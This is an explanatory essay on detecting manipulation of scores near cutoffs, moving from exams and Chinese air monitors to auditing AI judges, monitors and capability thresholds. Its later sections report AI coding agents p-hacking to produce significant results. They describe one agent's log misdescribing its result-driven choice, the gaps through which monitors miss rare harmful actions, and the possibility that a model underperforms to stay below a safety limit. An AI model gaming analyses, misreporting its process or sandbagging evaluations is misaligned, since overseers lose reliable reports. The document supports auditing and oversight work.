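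The cameras cut poor students' chance of passing by 14.3 percentage points, compared with 8.1 points for other students. Differences in earlier school marks explained little of this gap. At one elite university, admitted students who had taken the exam under cameras were 2.4% less likely to be poor. There is no such direct evidence for other universities, though many also relied on Baccalaureate scores.

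Borcan and colleagues think cameras widened the gap between poor and richer students mainly because pooled bribes had bought lax supervision for the whole room, including students who had paid nothing. Cameras stopped this but could not record a private deal with an examiner. Part of the gap already existed, because the fraud had hidden how far behind many poor students were. The cameras lowered results at all but the top scores, so the cheating was not confined to nudges. But the same thing could happen near a pass mark, where a board that stops the manipulation open to everyone and misses the kind that costs money will favour richer students.

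#### Automatic air monitors in China

China took discretion away from the officials who reported air pollution. Their promotion depended partly on meeting targets, and some cities had misreported their air quality around the cutoff for a "blue-sky day". From 2012, the government connected monitoring stations to a system that sends readings to the central authorities in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compared reports from just before and just after the change at 654 stations in 123 cities.

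Reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, equal to 35% of the average level afterwards. Satellite measurements showed no jump then, and the cities kept the same PM10 instruments, so the air had probably not changed. Greenstone and colleagues also estimated underreporting separately for 74 cities and found it was significant in 33. Underreporting tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

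They conclude that the manipulation extended well beyond days near the cutoff. An official could leave out the most polluted hours or write down a lower number on any day, and most of those changes would not have produced a jump at the blue-sky limit. An auditor who looked only for such a jump would have underestimated the problem.

Automation stops people from altering a reading after the instrument has recorded it, but they can still alter what the instrument measures. Chinese media have reported people spraying water in front of monitors, although Greenstone and colleagues think this may be less common than false reporting was. The pressure to manipulate may also have shifted to other figures. *E vs G*, a 2025 conference paper, links the monitoring policy to earnings manipulation by Chinese companies.

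#### Keeping what teachers know

China lost little by removing its officials' discretion, because a working instrument could measure anything they knew about the particles in the air. Teachers, however, often know something about a student that an exam doesn't measure. In the earlier calculation, a student with a mark of 63, whose other work suggested a true score of about 70, had a 59% chance of deserving to pass, but a central marker who has never met the student will record a fail.

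A board could use the teacher's knowledge without letting the teacher aim at the cutoff, by asking for a predicted score before the exam and combining it with the mark. With the errors assumed in that calculation (3 points for the mark and 4 for the teacher's estimate), the best formula is

final score = 0.64 × mark + 0.36 × prediction

The student with a mark of 63 and a prediction of 70 gets 65.5 and passes. A student with a prediction of 60 who scores 66 on a good day gets 63.8 and fails. A teacher who quietly adds points would have corrected the first student's mark but not the second's.

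Teachers could inflate their predictions, but they would not yet know how far short of the cutoff a student would fall. They would also have to raise a prediction by almost three points to move the final score by one. This makes inflating a prediction a clumsy way to get a particular student across the cutoff. Teachers who wanted to help would have to inflate many predictions, and the board could look for this by comparing each class's predictions with its marks. If the predictions for a class of 30 averaged 8 points above its marks, the gap would be hard to explain as honest error.

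## Auditing AI evaluators and monitors

An operator can run an AI evaluator on the same answer many times, change one sentence of its instructions, such as the one stating the pass mark, and see whether the score changes. This test can identify individual answers whose scores were nudged, which the audits of New York's exams could not do. A teacher cannot mark an essay again as if for the first time, and nobody can find out what score the same teacher would have given it under a different pass mark.

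The operator needs to save each case's raw score and verdict, along with the exact instructions and model version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports, from 14,882 judgments, that a replacement judge can rank cases differently as well as be stricter or more lenient overall. It recommends first trying the new judge on a fixed set of familiar cases. The operator can adjust the scores if only the overall severity has changed, but has to rescore the old cases if the ranking has changed. A judge that can no longer tell the cases apart is unfit for use.

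### Bunching when the judge likes round numbers

Once the scores are saved, the operator can check for bunching at the cutoff. A spike there is weak evidence of manipulation on its own, because AI judges give certain scores unusually often even when nothing depends on them. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) describes 64,000 scores that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 gave to summaries on a scale from 1 to 100. Most fell between 70 and 100, with peaks at round numbers and an outsized share at 90 and 95. *CBEval* (2024) found a similar pattern in the grades a model gave to 1,000 student essays. Across its experiments, the models' most common score was 65, which is also New York's pass mark.

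The scores that judges favour depend on the scale. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), when judges scored answers from 3.7 to 4.7, a third of their scores were exactly 4.6. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 58.5% were exactly 7.0. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, 4.6 becomes 90 and 7.0 becomes 80, so with a cutoff at 85, an answer given the favoured score would pass on the first scale and fail on the second.

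*Placebo scores*, meaning other round scores where no decision changes, are a poor baseline for AI judges, which give some round numbers more often than others. If the threshold is 65, a judge that tends to give 65 anyway would appear to be manipulating scores when compared with its own scores at 60 and 70. The numbers a judge gives most often also differ between models and change when the prompt describes a particular task, according to *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026). *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that the score given to a reference answer also substantially affects the scores a judge gives. A baseline from another model or task is therefore of little use.

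A better baseline than a smooth curve is the same judge's scores for the same answers when it isn't told of any cutoff. Suppose a judge scores 10,000 answers with a stated pass mark of 65, and 900 get exactly 65, while about 150 get 64 and about 150 get 66. A smooth curve would suggest that the judge had raised about 750 answers to the pass mark. If the judge still gives 880 answers a 65 when its instructions mention no pass mark, nearly all of the spike comes from its habit of giving 65s. If it gives only 530 answers a 65, the pass mark accounts for about 370, far more than chance would produce.

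The operator should also have a person or a different model re-score cases on both sides of the cutoff, since the same judge tends to repeat its own errors. Suppose this second marker rereads 100 answers that just passed and 100 that just failed. If it fails 35 of the passes and passes 33 of the fails, the judge is noisy but doesn't favor either result. If the figures are 35 and 8, either the judge is too lenient or the second marker is too strict. Having the second marker also score a batch of higher-scoring answers can show whether the difference is confined to the cutoff, as in the targeted re-marking of exam scripts.

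### Running the evaluator again with one thing changed

An operator can test whether a cutoff influences an evaluator by changing the cutoff. The evaluator scores the same answers twice, first with a stated pass mark of 65 and then with 75, while the rest of its instructions stay the same. The table shows how the average score of four answers would change from the first run to the second for four imaginary evaluators.

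| Evaluator | Answer usually scored 50 | Usually 63 | Usually 73 | Usually 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the cutoff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lifts near misses to the cutoff | 0 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Moves a fifth of the way towards any number in its instructions | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Takes the cutoff as the definition of "adequate" | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Only the second evaluator is nudging scores over the cutoff. It raises the 63 by two points when the pass mark is 65 but not when it is 75, and it raises the 73 only when the pass mark is 75. The last evaluator changes its scores by far more, but its verdicts stay the same, and an operator who tells a judge that 75 is a pass may want it to adjust its scores to fit that scale. A test that reported only whether scores changed with the cutoff would not distinguish the three evaluators.

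Noise is less of an obstacle here than with exam scripts because the evaluator can score the same answer many times. If its scores for one answer have a standard deviation of 3 points, 40 runs at each cutoff make a 2-point lift equal to three standard errors. A 1-point lift would need about 160 runs at each cutoff to reach the same level. The operator should choose the near misses from one set of scores and measure them with fresh ones, because an answer picked for an unusually low score tends to score higher the next time anyway.

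A similar comparison can show whether telling an evaluator the consequences of its verdict changes the verdict. One copy reads a note describing the consequences, and another reads a note of the same length about something irrelevant. The experiment with notes about retraining and shutdown lacked this control.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on eight judges. The judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, and a text needed 4.0 for acceptance. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the marking guide. A second version added that the text was a revision, and a third also gave the attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4.0, so it contained no information about the text.

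Most judges scored more harshly when the prompt included the earlier score. These are the changes from the plain prompt for the six judges whose average scores shifted most.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
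| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |

Gemma's average score moved about a quarter as far as DeepSeek-R1's, but the shift caused more rejections. The number of verdicts that change depends on how many scores started close to 4.0, so an auditor has to compare verdicts as well as averages.

For GPT-4.1, the judge examined most closely, the presence of a failing score mattered much more than its size. A warning to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the shift in the numerical test. An operator who finds such an effect would do better to remove the earlier score from the prompt than to ask the judge to ignore it, and the same probably applies to the cutoff.

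Anyone designing such a test should add the earlier score and the attempt number in separate prompts. The experiment's third prompt added both at once, so Kapetanovic and colleagues can't say how much of the extra effect came from the score alone. They base their margins of error on the 20 texts, not the 185,271 usable scores they collected. Scoring one text a thousand times shows how the evaluator treats that text but not how it would treat another, so an operator who wants to judge the evaluator in general should spend the budget on more cases.

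### AI agents that look for a significant result

Some AI systems choose how to analyse the data as well as what score to give. Coding agents now analyse data for researchers, and they face the same 5% cutoff for statistical significance that can lead people to p-hack. Studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about how readily agents p-hack, partly because the models kept changing.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, but did not tell them to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and reported one, and the reports tended to agree with the assigned belief. On immigration, the gap between the two sides' estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Reviewing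 the reports one at a time did not expose the bias, because it lay in which analysis the agent explored and reported, and each analysis could be reasonable on its own. AI reviewers found no major error in 137 of 160 reports, and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of the 40 reports sampled for them.

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) repeated the immigration experiment and got much the same result with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, however, no agent reported a significant effect in line with its assigned belief. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) also found that a stated belief hardly affected the estimates or conclusions of two agents, Claude Code and Codex.

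An explicit request had a bigger effect. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked the agents to pick the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis, the number of Claude Code runs that concluded in its favour rose from 2 of 20 to 18, though the estimates barely moved. In most of those favourable runs, the agent had never written down what result would count as support, rather than lowering its standard of evidence. Codex went only from 3 runs to 5. An auditor who saw only Claude Code's estimates would have found nothing wrong, and the conclusions alone would not have shown that the evidence was unchanged. This is another reason to keep both, and to fix the rule that connects them before the analysis starts.

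*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) found that prompts encouraging agents to search for a confirming result did not make them less accurate at reproducing published findings, and Codex's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 74.1%. But the test could hardly have shown harm from the search, because the agents had the original papers and the prompts pushed them towards the published result, which was also the right answer.

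Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, so any significant effect an agent found was a false positive. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, the participants and the statistical model. A test chosen in advance would give a false positive about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect in 54% of datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. The request invited a search, so these rates don't apply to agents with a fixed plan, but researchers do make requests like this. Three of the four agents corrected nearly all of their significant findings for the number of tests somewhere in their reports, but none of the four put the corrected figure in the headline result.

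#### Replaying the agent

In November 2026, Gunsilius and colleagues published a way to detect and correct this selection by running the agent again on other versions of the data. The correction is

corrected p = p × λ

where λ (lambda) is the chance that the agent picks this analysis when its p-value is this small or smaller, divided by the chance that it picks the analysis at all. If the agent's choice has nothing to do with the result, λ is 1 and the p-value stands.

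Suppose there is no real effect and an agent chooses between two analyses, picking the first with probability 1 − p, where p is the first analysis's p-value. The agent picks the first analysis half the time overall, but 97.5% of the time when its p-value is 0.05 or less. The ratio of these rates, λ, is 0.975/0.5, or 1.95. A reported p-value of 0.05 should therefore count as 0.0975, because p-values of 0.05 or less turn up in 9.75% of the datasets where the agent picks this analysis, compared with 5% of all datasets.

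Nobody knows an agent's chances in advance, so the method estimates them:

1. The agent analyses the full data and hands over its code along with its result.
2. The auditor draws many random subsamples of the data and runs that code on each one.
3. The auditor sorts the subsamples into those where the p-value is at least as small as the original and those where it is larger.
4. A fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt, analyses subsamples from each group and chooses its own analysis.
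5. The auditor counts how often the copies choose the original analysis in each group.

In one application, GPT-6-Luna had to find the most compelling result about immigration and welfare for a think tank. It reported that immigration went with lower support for helping the unemployed, with a p-value of 0.0123. In its log, it called its comparison of six outcomes a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". The replays told a different story. Copies chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 subsamples where it looked at least as good, and on 32 of 500 where it looked worse. The overall chance of choosing it is then

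0.0123 × 15.8% + 0.9877 × 6.4% ≈ 6.5%

so λ is 15.8/6.5, or about 2.4, and the corrected p-value is about 0.03. The agent had selected its result, but the result was still significant.

| Data | Replays per analysis | Significant as the agents reported it | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 640 | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Real studies with a fake treatment | 240 | 97.1% | 5.9% |
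| Simulated trial, employment up 6.2 points | 240 | 100% | 49.5% |
| Simulated trial, employment up 9.6 points | 240 | 100% | 87.9% |

The correction brings false positives back to about the normal rate, but it misses some real effects. A test of employment chosen in advance would have detected the smaller effect 78.8% of the time and the larger one 99.0% of the time. Some results also can't be corrected. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials with no effect, none of the 640 copies chose the original analysis again. In such cases, the method treats the result as not significant.

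The agents' own corrections were less reliable. For a famous study of minimum wages and employment, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while replays raised it only to 0.053. It counted between 6 and 194 tests when analysing different subsamples, so the correction depended heavily on which run the researcher read.

Replays of GPT-6-Luna on the same data produced p-values that bunched just below 0.05, but the method does not depend on bunching. Replays show what the agent would have reported if the data had come out differently, so they can also expose the kinds of p-hacking that Faridani proved undetectable from reported results.

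The method depends on assumptions that an auditor cannot fully check. Copies working on a subsample must select results in roughly the way the agent does on the full data. The agent must also describe its analysis truthfully, because the copies use that description to decide whether their own analysis matches. Finally, the copies must not notice anything odd. In early trials, agents noticed that the number of cases did not match the accompanying notes and spent time trying to explain the mismatch, so Gunsilius and colleagues changed the notes to fit each subsample.

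The most restrictive assumption is that the researcher writes the prompt without seeing the results. If researchers read the agent's report, rewrite the prompt and run the agent again, they are selecting results themselves, and nobody can replay their choices.

### Certifying an audit when the platform can choose what is measured

A company under audit may be able to lower its score without changing what the score is meant to measure. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, May 2026) studies this problem for regulators who measure how much harmful content a platform recommends. An automatic classifier gives each post a harm score, and the platform passes if the average score of the posts it shows is below a limit. The platform can keep recommending the same harmful message in whichever wording, caption or thumbnail the classifier scores lowest.

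In one invented example, each of three kinds of harmful post has one version that scores between 0.85 and 0.95 and another that scores between 0.10 and 0.15. If the limit is 0.10, a platform can show only harmful posts and still pass.

The proposed remedy is to group all versions of the same message and give every version the highest score in its group, so that switching versions gains nothing. With a limit of 0.20, the platform that maximises its own benefit then shows 7.4% harmful posts instead of 100%. In 500 randomly generated catalogues, the average fell from 100% to 11.6%.

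The remedy also comes with a guarantee:

harmful share ≤ measured score / α + η

Here α (alpha) is the lowest group score among the harmful groups, and η (eta) is the largest share of the posts shown that the auditor could have mislabelled. Every correctly labelled harmful post adds at least α to the total score, so a low average limits how many of them the platform can be showing. In the example, α is 0.85, so if the labels are perfect (η = 0), a platform with a measured score of 0.20 can be showing at most 0.20/0.85, or 23.5%, harmful posts. The guarantee holds whatever the platform is trying to achieve.

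The limit covers only versions on the auditor's published list, not versions the platform invents later or pressure on the regulator over how to draw up the list. The classifier must also give a high score to at least one version of every harmful message. If it misses every version of one message and the highest score among them is 0.05, the formula gives 0.20/0.05, or 400%, which sets no effective limit.

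The guarantee depends on how strictly versions are grouped. When Burnat and Davidson required stronger evidence that two versions meant the same thing, one harmful pair in a small example split up. This left its low-scoring version alone in a group, and α fell from 0.85 to 0.10. Looser grouping gives a tighter guarantee but may group harmless posts with harmful ones.

Labelling errors matter more than their average suggests, because a platform can choose to show only posts that the auditor has mislabelled. Burnat and Davidson therefore want to limit the error rate for each version of a message, and propose that at least three people judge every version of every harmful message. With an α of 0.90 and an error rate of up to 18% for any version, a measured score of 0.20 would guarantee only that the harmful share was at most about 40%.

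The paper does not carry out this labelling procedure, and its examples use made-up classifier scores. The mathematics is sound, but nobody yet knows what α and η would be on a real platform, or whether the guarantee would be tight enough to use.

The remedy would also suit AI evaluators, since an operator can reword an answer several times, score each version and keep the worst score. A developer would then gain much less from polishing the wording until the answer scores well. The rewordings would have to preserve the answer's quality, which is harder than preserving the meaning of a short post.

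### Monitors and rare events

Harmful actions by an AI system are usually rare, which makes a monitor much harder to audit than an exam. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor's suspicion scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 for harmless actions and another with a mean of 50 for harmful ones, both with a standard deviation of 10.

| Alert cutoff | False alarms | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed |
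|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 22,700 | 84 | 16 |
| 45 | about 6,200 | 69 | 31 |
| 50 | about 1,350 | 50 | 50 |

Raising the cutoff from 40 to 50 avoids more than 21,000 false alarms but misses 34 more harmful actions. Even at 50, only about one alert in 28 flags a harmful action. The right cutoff depends on how many alerts people can review and how much damage a missed action could do.

A distribution audit is almost useless here. With the cutoff at 45, about 2,000 harmless actions and three or four harmful ones score between 44 and 45. Ten more harmful actions just below the cutoff would raise the count by less than a quarter of a standard error. An exam board may be able to tolerate ten undeserved passes, but one of those ten actions could be a serious data theft.

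Reviewing a random sample of the actions that raised no alert is unbiased but slow. If people check 1,000 of them, they have about a 3% chance of finding even one of the 31 missed actions. Checking 1,000 actions with scores between 40 and 45, where about 15 of the missed actions fall, raises that chance to about 60%. Only the random sample can find the other 16 or so, which score below 40, so an operator needs both kinds of review.

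Operators can get around the shortage of harmful cases by planting records of known harmful behaviour in the monitor's ordinary work, as English exam boards do with seeds. With 200 planted records, the operator can estimate the share that the monitor catches to within about 7 percentage points. Even a perfect result doesn't show that the monitor catches everything, because a monitor that misses 1% of harmful actions has about a 5% chance of catching all of 300 planted ones. Planted records also cover only the kinds of harm that somebody thought of.

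An operator can rerun a monitor as easily as any other evaluator. If the monitor is a language model, the operator can have it score the same record with and without context that should be irrelevant, such as the name of the company that built the agent. A change in the score would show a bias, and the operator would not have to wait for a real incident to find it.

### Capability cutoffs with one score per model

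AI companies' safety frameworks set limits on dangerous abilities, and a model that crosses one triggers stronger safeguards. Each model may have only one score, and its developer usually chooses the test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies word their limits differently and often use private tests, so outsiders can't easily check whether a model has crossed a limit.

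They propose a common limit for AI that speeds up AI research. A company crosses it if its models improve at least five times as fast as the earlier trend over at least three months. To measure improvement, they use an index that combines many benchmark scores:

rate = (new model's score − earlier model's score) / time between their releases

In July 2026, they applied this to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released in April with a score of 161. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 152 but was only 61 days older, less than the three-month minimum, so they used Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 and was 134 days older. Scores rose by 43.6 points a year between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, compared with a trend of 16.4 points a year between two earlier Claude models, a ratio of 2.66. Using Opus 4.6 instead would have given a ratio of 3.29.

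Both ratios are well below the limit of 5. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it in the first calculation, so small errors in reading the scores from a chart don't affect the result. But changing the comparison model alone moved the ratio by almost a quarter, which would have determined whether a model closer to the limit crossed it.

The choice of limit matters even more, because the same scores can look comfortable against one limit and worrying against another. Anthropic's own framework refers to a doubling of the rate of progress, and both ratios are above 2. The model did not necessarily cross Anthropic's limit, though, because that limit refers to two years' progress in one year and applies only if automated research plausibly caused much of the speed-up.

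A company can also change the ratio by changing the release date. If a model had a ratio of 5.2 after 134 days, waiting another six days would bring it below 5 without changing the model. Anterola and colleagues note that companies could delay a release for this reason, and that outside auditors may then need to see models before release.

Other scores have been much closer to a limit. Before testing how much its models helped people write protocols relevant to biological weapons, Anthropic set a limit of 2 times the unaided score. Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97. Anterola and colleagues point out that the trials were small and came without confidence intervals. If the standard error was 0.1, a model whose true figure was 2.1 would score below 2 about one time in six.

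A single score of 1.97 against a limit of 2 isn't enough to show manipulation, because one score has no distribution to examine and an honest test can produce the same result. Even if every company used the same test, an auditor with 30 results near the limit would need at least 21 below it before chance became an unlikely explanation. With a handful of leading models a year, collecting 30 results could take a decade. Models also improve over time, so more of them would naturally score just below a limit before the first ones crossed it. A model may itself benefit from scoring below a limit, so a low score doesn't always indicate low ability.

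The remaining option is the case audit, which should first check the developer's choices. A company can commit to the test, the comparison model and the trend before it sees any results, and let outsiders repeat the measurement. It can also treat any score within the margin of error as having crossed the limit. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 4, when it applied a lower biological limit as a precaution because its tests could not rule out that the model had crossed it. Such a rule gives the developer a reason to run better tests, because a small or noisy test makes it harder to stay below the limit.
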